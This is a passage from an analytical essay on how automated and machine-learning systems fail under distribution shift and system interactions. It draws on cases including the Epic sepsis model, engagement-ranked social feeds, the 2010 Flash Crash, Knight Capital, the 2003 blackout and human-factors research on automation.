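Suppose the utility is choosing between two forecasters, A and B. One day in ten in the training data was hot, but the planners expect half the days next summer to be hot.

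| Forecaster | Error on mild days | Error on hot days | Average if 10% are hot | Average if 50% are hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| B | 3% | 4% | 3.1% | 3.5% |

By the unweighted average, A looks better. The weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a mild day and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a hot one. A's weighted error is then

0.9 × 0.56 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 × 8 ≈ 5.0 percent,

which matches its true average for next summer. B's comes to 3.5 percent, so the utility should choose B. It can also use the weights in training, so that the algorithm puts more effort into the hot days.

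Weighting the records makes the result depend on fewer days. Statisticians measure this effect with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². With 100 hot days among 1,000, the weighted records carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. With only ten hot days, each has a weight of 50 and the effective sample size drops to about 40, so one unusual afternoon can change which forecaster is chosen.

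Reweighting can work with only a few hot days, but it needs at least one. If the data contain none, p(x) is zero for hot days, the weight q(x)/p(x) is undefined, and the derivation fails at the step that divides by p(x). Software may not flag this. It will give every mild day a weight of 0.5/1 and estimate A's error for next summer at 0.5 × 2 = 1 percent, which is lower than A's error has ever been. Rescaling the weights gives 2 percent, which still leaves out the hot half of the summer.

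### A bound on the error in a new domain

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse a model can do when the distribution changes. It applies to yes-or-no questions. Let err_p(f) be the share of wrong answers in training conditions, err_q(f) the share in use, and F the set of models that the training could have produced. Then for every f in F,

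err_q(f) ≤ err_p(f) + ½ d(p, q) + λ.

The error in training conditions, err_p(f), is easy to estimate from examples held back from training. The distance d(p, q) is twice the largest value, over all pairs of models f and f′ in F, of

|share of inputs from p on which f and f′ disagree − share of inputs from q on which they disagree|.

It requires inputs from both domains but no answers. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of err_p(g) + err_q(g) that any model g in F can achieve. A large λ means that no model in F does well in both domains.

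To prove the bound, let g be the model that attains λ. In the new domain, f can be wrong only where g is wrong or where f disagrees with g, so err_q(f) is at most err_q(g) plus their rate of disagreement under q. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement under p by at most ½ d(p, q). Under p, f and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most err_p(f) + err_p(g). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

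Measuring λ requires correct answers from the new domain, which developers usually lack. Suppose the forecaster only predicts whether demand will exceed a power station's capacity. On one winter evening in ten, the correct answer was no before heat pumps arrived and is yes now. The distribution of weather and calendar inputs hasn't changed, so d(p, q) is zero, but every possible model gets those evenings wrong in either the old data or the new. λ is therefore at least 0.1, and no check of the inputs would reveal it.

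The bound can also be much too pessimistic. Suppose F includes a network that recognises NIH pictures as accurately as the one Zech and colleagues trained, and another that always answers no. The two disagree on 99.95 percent of NIH pictures and at most 0.02 percent of Mount Sinai's. Then ½ d(p, q) is at least 0.999, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Yet the detector trained at NIH lost only 0.055 of AUC on Mount Sinai's pictures. Its error rates could in principle have been far worse, and only testing it on labelled Mount Sinai pictures could show whether they were.

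### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model in 2018 that scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of their 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially below what Epic had reported. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

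Epic disputed the study. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the study's authors, who agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong and attributed the difference to how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas the Michigan team wanted to know when a patient became septic. A model can predict billing codes well and still be of little use to clinicians treating patients. In the notation above, the two sides were using different y's, so part of the gap would remain even if Michigan's patients were exactly like Epic's.

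The model also likely learned a shortcut, since it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order helps predict sepsis without giving the doctor new information.

The figure of 0.63 comes from one hospital and from a version that Epic has since replaced. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external validations. That version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version, released in 2022, trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis.

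In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at every site.

| Health system | AUC, second version | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
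|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The improvement supports the machine-learning researchers' view, because the hospitals and their patients were the same and only the model had changed. But all four systems had first tuned the model on their own records, so nobody knows how it would perform without that step. Its performance still varies a great deal from place to place. If Michigan used Emory's alert score of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Staff anywhere would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, a rule that excluded 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases from the analysis.

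### Engagement as a proxy for satisfaction

With the sepsis model, everyone wanted to predict the same illness and argued about how to record it. A social network has nothing comparable to record. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains, the aim of keeping users entertained is too vague to determine which post a person should see next. Platforms therefore predict actions they can count and rank posts by a weighted sum:

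score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Twitter's April 2023 formula for scoring posts covered ten types of engagement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that the network, now called X, gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 2 percent chance of getting a reply scores as high as one with a 54 percent chance of getting a like.

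Engagement is a good proxy for satisfaction when people respond to posts they enjoy, as they mostly do with recipes or football, but a worse one when they respond because a post annoyed them. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which set a post came from. The researchers compared the two sets for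 each user rather than assigning people to different feeds.

| Outcome, compared with the chronological posts | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author of a political post expresses anger | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
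| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

By the usual convention in psychology, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. So the ranking made the feed noticeably angrier but only slightly changed how much users wanted what they saw, raising it overall and lowering it for politics. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

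This is hard to call a domain failure, because the participants were ordinary adults using Twitter for its ordinary purpose, and the ranking promoted engagement, as its designers intended. The case fits the machine-learning researchers' account better, since the trouble comes from what the model learned to predict. The proxy could still be said to have a narrower domain than the product, because it serves users tolerably well across all posts but poorly on political ones. On that reading, a network that licensed the recommender only for entertainment, like the invented one in this article's first table, would be right to exclude politics, but Twitter set no such limit.

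What users say they want is also open to dispute. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by users' stated wishes, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side.

### When the ranking changes the behaviour

A recommender influences what people click, and those clicks become its next training data, whereas a pneumonia detector doesn't change what pneumonia looks like in an X-ray. If f_t is the ranking in month t, the data for month t + 1 come from a distribution that depends on f_t. The platform also records no reactions to posts it never showed, so p(x) is zero for those posts and importance weighting fails, as it did for the missing hot days. Showing a few posts at random would help, though users would find some of them dull.

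Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop of this kind on X. They compared the values that 715 American users professed with those expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from among these tended to conflict slightly with those values (−0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans. Users mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but the posts they replied to matched their values much less. The researchers propose that users reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more such posts. They have not tested this causal explanation, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 labelled actions by 149 people.

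A 2023 trial provides evidence that a ranking changes behaviour. According to Nature Asia, researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who received the algorithmic feed used the site more and adopted more conservative policy priorities, but switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), who ran the trial, attribute this asymmetry partly to the algorithm leading users to conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. This also complicates the audit by Milli and colleagues, because users may have found the accounts in their chronological feeds through the ranking. However, an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, detected no significant change in users' hostility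 towards political opponents within three months.

Habits can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the ranking. In the spring of 2020, lockdowns closed offices, schools and gyms within weeks. Someone who watched a home-exercise video in January was probably interested in fitness, but by April the same person might have had nowhere else to exercise. A model trained on the previous year's data would have made wrong predictions from such clicks, and an electricity forecaster could no longer assume that demand on a Tuesday would follow the usual working-day pattern. These were cases of concept shift, so more data from 2019 would not have corrected the errors.

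### Whether better testing would have been enough

A sceptic could accept all these findings but argue that they reveal nothing special about learned models, only that developers released products without testing them properly and that independent researchers found the faults when they did the tests. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), a commentary on the Michigan study, is subtitled "The Importance of External Validation". Raji, Kumar and colleagues complain more broadly in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that people debate the ethics of AI systems without first asking whether the systems work.

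The sceptic is largely right about the sepsis model. The Michigan team used existing patient records, and a similar comparison at a few outside hospitals could have exposed the weakness before hundreds of others adopted the model.

But one outside test can easily give the wrong answer. A developer who trained the pneumonia detector at NIH and tested it only in Indiana would have seen the AUC fall from 0.750 to 0.725, a difference well within chance. At Mount Sinai, the same network scored 0.695. A good result at one institution also doesn't guarantee good results on other patients there. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a chest X-ray detector for COVID-19 that scored 0.76 on one group of patients and 0.67 on another from the same place, collected over a partly different period.

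Some shortcuts go undetected no matter how many hospitals a model is tested in. Zech and colleagues describe a detector for pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, that might learn to recognise the tubes doctors insert to treat it. Treated patients have these tubes at every hospital, so the detector could pass every external test. In an emergency department, it might miss the patients who most need help, because they haven't been treated yet and have no tubes. To catch this, testers would have to exclude treated patients, which requires knowing in advance what decision the detector is meant to support.

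Testing before release also cannot cover later changes, such as heat pumps or a lockdown, and a few test sites cannot represent every hospital. Because the updated sepsis model's performance varied so much between health systems, Wong and colleagues advised hospitals in 2026 to validate it on their own patients. A safety engineer would recognise this advice, which amounts to using the model only where somebody has shown that it works. Validation requires each hospital to establish which of its patients really had sepsis, and to repeat this when its patients or practices change.

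## The view that the fault lies in how systems interact: trading and power grids

Accident theorists object that a hospital can validate the sepsis model on its own patients and still miss the worst failures, because two systems that each work well alone can do harm together. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument about nuclear plants and other hazardous technology in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies it to AI.

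Perrow's theory rests on two properties of systems. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see, so a small change can have a sudden and disproportionate effect. An assembly line lacks this property, because a jam at one station holds up the next and the cause is easy to see. *Tight coupling* means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others, with little slack to absorb it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow held that any system with both properties will eventually have a *normal accident*, in which several events combine in a way its operators cannot understand at the time. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, though they may be rare.

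If Perrow is right, the systems themselves can create the unfamiliar conditions behind an out-of-scope failure. Each program does what its designers intended, but together the programs create a situation that no designer planned for.

### Rating a system before it fails

Williams and Yampolskiy want to find such dangers before an accident. They begin with whatever the AI's output controls, such as a valve or a stream of orders, and ask how easily a person could step in if the output were wrong. The answer depends on four things:

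- *Time delay* is how long an output takes to have a significant effect. An order of magnitude is enough.
- *Observability*, from 0 to 5, is how well people can see what the system is doing.
- *Human attention* is how many hours a day somebody watches the system when nothing seems wrong, or how long it goes between checks.
- *Correctability*, also from 0 to 5, is how easily an operator can manage a failure. It is high if people can switch the AI off without disruption or a backup can take over quickly.

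They then grade the coupling and the complexity around the AI and use a grid to find the risk of a system accident. Tight coupling with simple interactions and loose coupling with complex interactions both give a medium risk. Tight coupling with complex interactions gives the highest grade, catastrophic.

The ratings below apply this method to two of the invented systems from the start of this article.

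| | Load forecaster | Trade-execution program |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Hours | Under a second |
| Observability | 2 | 1 |
| Human attention | One hour a day | A few glances a day |
| Correctability | 5 (staff can forecast by hand) | 2 (a trader can stop it but cannot take back a sale) |
| Coupling | Medium | Tight |
| Interactions | Moderate | Complex |
| Risk of a system accident | Medium | Catastrophic |

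Williams and Yampolskiy base rules on the ratings. If the delay is very short and people cannot see or do not watch what is happening, the system needs a separate component or protocol to oversee it. If correctability is low and nobody can take the AI offline, its owners should maintain a backup that uses no AI. If any risk is medium or above, they call for simplifying the system around the AI and adding central control to it. The first rule fits the trading program because it acts in milliseconds, too fast for a trader who looks up twice an hour to supervise.

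### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and no news could explain it. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. They focused on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

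At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast traders, longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs (who profit from price gaps between markets) absorbed the first sales. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had dropped to fewer than 1,050, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

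The program used trading volume as a measure of *liquidity*, the market's ability to absorb sales without a large price change. On most days, a busy market has plenty of buyers. But volume counts every trade, including those between fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves, and the program's own sales add to it.

A simplified example shows how this can feed on itself. Suppose other people trade B = 6,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. If the program sells s_t contracts in minute t, total volume is B + m × s_t, and in the next minute it sells

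s_(t+1) = 0.09 × (B + m × s_t).

| Minute | Contracts sold if m = 1 | If m = 6 | If m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| 2 | 589 | 832 | 1,123 |
| 3 | 593 | 989 | 1,753 |
| 4 | 593 | 1,074 | 2,433 |
| 5 | 593 | 1,120 | 3,168 |

The number of people who want to keep the contracts is the same in every column. Selling levels off as long as 0.09 × m is below 1, which means each contract changes hands no more than 11 times. With m = 6, selling settles at about 1,174 contracts a minute, but with m = 12 it keeps rising until the order runs out.

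The actual figures are consistent with some feedback. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports an average of 2,397,639 contracts a day over the three preceding days, or about 5,900 a minute. At that volume the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed more than two hours to finish. During the crash it sold an average of about 2,600 a minute. This shows that the program sped up as volume rose, but not how much of that rise came from its own sales. Many others were also selling. Near the bottom of the crash, traders who ended the day as large net sellers were together selling 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute.

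The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied causing any disruption. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily and that the E-mini's price had risen during part of its selling. An accident theorist can accept both points, because they would expect a crash to involve an order that is harmless on most days.

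Safeguards interacted too. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level. Each order made sense for its owner, but on May 6 falling prices triggered many of them when few people were buying, and the extra sales pushed prices down further. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes.

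### The dispute over high-frequency traders

Many people blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell large numbers of contracts and hold them only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential exchange records, which identify the account behind each trade, to class 16 of the 15,422 accounts active that day as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounted for 29 percent of the day's volume but rarely held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, roughly a twentieth of what the mutual fund wanted to sell. They could trade heavily but could not take on much of the risk.

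Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders had behaved differently during the fall. They related second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings to recent price changes and found almost no statistically significant departure from the usual pattern. They conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When a price is about to drop, these programs sell to the last buyers at the old price before slower traders can. This moves the price a few milliseconds early on a calm day, but it accelerates the fall when prices are already dropping and buyers are scarce.

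This finding fits the accident theorists' view well, since the same programs did harm in one market but not in another. It is hard to check because the CFTC closed the data to academics after the first results came out. Kirilenko and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone will ever replicate their work. The fall also lasted only about 800 seconds, so a moderate change in behaviour could have gone undetected.

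In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", or placing large sell orders he meant to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the full record of orders millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They support the regulators' account, but cannot rule out that a program watched for such distant orders and drove other traders away. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, offer "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between markets broke down, so the large seller could reach only the buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge reports their finding that prices had stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks in which this happened first were the first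 to crash.

Even the effect of the five-second pause is uncertain. Kirilenko and colleagues think it helped and recommend more such pauses, and regulators later adopted market-wide limits on price movements. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that, as prices fell, reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund were taking longer and longer to reach the public. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and prices immediately began to recover. Traders may have returned because they could trust the prices again. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and say the pause may have been necessary for the labels to be corrected.

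The mutual fund's program followed a fixed rule and used no machine learning. Nobody outside the firms knows whether other programs trading that afternoon used it, because researchers do not have those programs' specifications.

A safety engineer would say that the fund should have set a lowest acceptable price, and a machine-learning researcher would recognise trading volume as a proxy that stopped tracking what it stood for. Both are right, and the accident theorists add that the proxy failed when it did because other programs were reacting to the sale. They can also point to the stop-loss orders as a warning that a price limit on every program could make all the buyers or sellers leave at once.

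### Knight Capital

Another trading disaster two years later had a much simpler cause. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, the brokerage firm was preparing its order router for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting the function.

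In late July 2012, a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When the market opened on August 1, orders with the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders without registering that they had been filled. While trying to stop this, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

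This failure was caused by software and involved no AI. In dependability engineering terms, Power Peg was a dormant fault that the flag activated. The orders were ordinary and the market was open as usual. Copying the code to one more server would have prevented the loss, whereas no comparable correction exists for the Flash Crash.

Tight coupling still helps explain the size of the loss. The SEC faulted Knight mainly for its missing controls. The router did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually read such messages. By Williams and Yampolskiy's scales, the router already combined a tiny time delay with almost no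 human attention before the bug occurred.

### The 2003 blackout

The lines in a power grid are tightly coupled by physics, so when one fails, its power shifts immediately to the others and may overload them. On August 14, 2003, a sequence of such failures that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

At about 2:14 that afternoon, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. Two of its processes had tried to change the same data at once, an error known as a race condition, and the program got stuck in a loop. A backup server took over, inherited the stalled program and failed as well, much as Ariane 5's identical spare had. The operators had no indication that the alarms had failed, and the lack of alarms looked the same as normal operation.

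BTW Media reports that the grid was within its operating limits until shortly before 3:05, when the first major line touched a tree and shut down. Two more lines followed over the next 40 minutes. Neighbouring utilities phoned to report trouble that FirstEnergy's operators could not see on their own screens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the official investigation concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area in time.

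This case also involved no AI, and the alarm fault was an ordinary software defect. If the trees had been trimmed back from the lines, the defect would only have inconvenienced the computer staff. Working alarms would have given the operators an hour to act on the loss of the lines. The two faults mattered because they occurred together, as Perrow's theory would suggest.

NERC, which set reliability standards for the North American grid, objected to this account. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), it attributed the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, which could have been corrected beforehand, rather than to "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line. This counts against the idea that such accidents are inevitable. If either trimmed trees or a reliable alarm would probably have been enough to prevent the blackout, a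 utility did not need to understand every possible interaction.

### Learned systems on the grid

This problem also arises with controllers that use machine learning. Since 2019 the French grid operator RTE has organised competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs manage a simulated grid. A program can reconnect lines, reroute power through substations and change the output of power stations. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects and its power shifts to other lines, so one poor decision can lead to a simulated blackout.

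The 2020 competition had two tracks that tested unusual conditions. In one, an adversary disconnected lines without warning, and in the other, the share of renewable power varied. Successful entries often took no action until a line came close to its limit, then simulated several possible actions before choosing one. These entries combined learning, fixed rules and physical simulation, so their results don't show how well a purely learned controller would do. A later edition also asked programs to alert a human operator when they predicted that they would fail.

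These competitions test how a controller handles interactions, which no collection of separate pictures or patient records can do. They are limited because the organisers choose the disturbances. A controller trained only on correct readings may cope well with a lost line but badly when the loss does not appear in its readings, as happened to FirstEnergy's operators. It would also need testing alongside other learned controllers, since a neighbour's program could react to the same overload and undo the first controller's remedy.

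Forecasters can interact without exchanging any messages. Suppose five neighbouring regions each use 10,000 megawatts, and each has a load forecaster with a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 percent, or 300 megawatts. The regions share reserve power stations. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the total is

300 × √5 ≈ 671 megawatts,

because one region's overestimate partly cancels another's underestimate. If all five err in the same direction by the same proportion, it is 5 × 300 = 1,500 megawatts. A reserve of twice the first figure, 1,342 megawatts, would then be too small to cover even one typical error.

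Shared weather forecasts, similar training data, a common supplier, or an event like the 2020 lockdowns, which changed working days in many places at once, can make the forecasters' errors correlated. Each forecaster may still meet its own target of 3 percent, so an engineer who examined them one at a time would approve all five.

The EU's rules on foreseeable misuse may require the provider of such a forecaster to assess how the forecaster interacts with other systems. In the example, though, no provider would know how strongly the five errors were correlated unless the regions pooled their records.

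### Explanation or hindsight

Critics of Perrow complain that his theory can explain any accident after the event but makes no predictions that could prove it wrong. If a complex, tightly coupled system runs safely for thirty years, a defender can say that its accident has not happened yet. A rival theory, high reliability theory, draws on studies of organisations that avoid major accidents for long periods and credits their training, redundancy, vigilance and shared goals. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two. In this account, staff gradually depart from written procedures while everything goes well, and the organisation then cannot cope when an emergency requires close coordination. This is plausible, but it makes the theory even harder to refute, because defenders can attribute any accident at a previously safe organisation to such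 drift.

The ratings also depend on judgment. Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the line between simple and complex interactions is "ultimately subjective", because a process that baffles a beginner can seem simple to an experienced operator. Their first case study, of a robot vacuum cleaner, underestimated the possible harm. They put the worst damage it could do by moving around a home at a few hundred dollars, but later added a footnote about a similar robot that became entangled in the hair of a person sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

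The theory is stronger when it specifies a mechanism with a measurable quantity. The feedback example implies that selling will run away once 0.09 × m exceeds 1, and a trading firm could avoid the danger by leaving its own sales, and any resales it can trace, out of the volume it follows. Menkveld and Yueshen's account implies that the stocks whose prices first diverge between venues should crash first. The forecasting example depends on a correlation that grid operators could calculate from old records. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower, longer-term traders, though they say other models would also fit the data.

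The accident theorists explain the crash after the fact, and they can explain why the market was fragile much better than why it broke at 2:42 p.m. Nobody can rerun May 6 without the mutual fund's order or without the pause, and Aldrich and colleagues accept that any of millions of actions that day might have set off the fall. For an engineer, knowing why a system is fragile is often more useful, because a price limit, a pause or a larger reserve can help even when nobody knows which order will trigger a failure.

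## The view that the fault lies with those who sell and rely on the system

NERC blamed the 2003 blackout on people and organisations rather than on a failed alarm processor. Two groups of writers take a similar position on automation in general. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, blame the way people come to depend on a system because it usually works, and then use it in conditions where it doesn't. Critics of the AI industry blame the way products are sold. They argue that many products fail at the job their makers advertise, so calling a failure "out of scope" can excuse a product that never worked.

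### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can because they think operators are unreliable, and they leave operators the tasks no one knows how to automate. In practice, operators watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level of output with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has spent years watching a computer do the work may be a beginner again. Operators mostly take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants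 by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency doesn't leave time for that.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system fails. Twenty years later, FirstEnergy's alarm system failed and its operators did not notice. Making operators keep a log does little good, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

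An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose a tank starts to leak and the controller opens the inlet valve to compensate. The level on the screen stays steady until the valve is fully open, and then it drops fast. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously, and she rejects graceful degradation as an aim for them. A gradual decline gives operators time to become suspicious only if they can see the error grow. A load forecaster's operators can see it because they learn the true demand a day later, but the operator of the leaking tank sees a steady level.

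The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how badly a handover from autopilot to pilots can go. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals high over the Atlantic blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected because it cannot fly without a reliable speed. The probes recovered within about a minute, but in the meantime one of the co-pilots had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

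The autopilot behaved as safety engineers would wish. When the conditions it was designed for no longer held, it stopped and handed control to its fallback, two co-pilots who had no training in flying by hand at that height. They took over at night, with unreliable instruments, when the task was unusually hard.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. If a process is cheap to stop, it should stop automatically. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. An aircraft can't stop in flight, but its crew usually has more than a few seconds to respond. For such cases she recommends practising the first response on a realistic simulator until it needs no thought, so that operators have time to think about what to do next. Operators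 can also keep their skills by running the process by hand for part of each shift. They can't rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined, so training has to cover general strategies as well. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from three ways it goes wrong. *Use* is an operator's free choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, in which people stop monitoring a system or let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of a system that would have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers automate a function, and managers install it, without regard for how well people will then be able to do their part. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may begin with a designer's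 or manager's decision.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. The ship's navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse can be just as persistent. Operators at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, and Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

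False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a monitor on the load forecaster catches 95 percent of the days outside the forecaster's domain and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the days inside it. If one day in a hundred is outside, 1,000 days will produce, on average, 9.5 true alarms and 49.5 false ones. Roughly five alarms in six are false, and staff who have learned to ignore the false alarms will probably ignore the true ones too.

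### Trust that is right on average and wrong on the day

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. They judge trust by three properties. *Calibration* is how well trust matches what the system can do. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes better from worse performance. *Specificity* is whether trust is tied to particular functions of a system and changes with conditions.

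Suppose the load forecaster comes within 3 percent of actual demand on 99 percent of days inside its domain but on only 60 percent of days outside it. Staff who forecast by hand come that close on 85 percent of days, whatever the weather. The forecaster's first 300 days all fall inside the domain, and it gets 297 of them right. The staff now expect it to be right 99 percent of the time, which is correct for days inside the domain. On day 301 the temperature reaches 42 °C, two degrees above the domain's limit, and nothing in the program stops it from forecasting. The staff still expect the same accuracy, although its chance of being right that day is 60 percent and they would do better by hand.

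They will be slow to find out. If they give every past day equal weight, their estimate after k hot days will be, on average,

(297 + 0.6k) / (300 + k).

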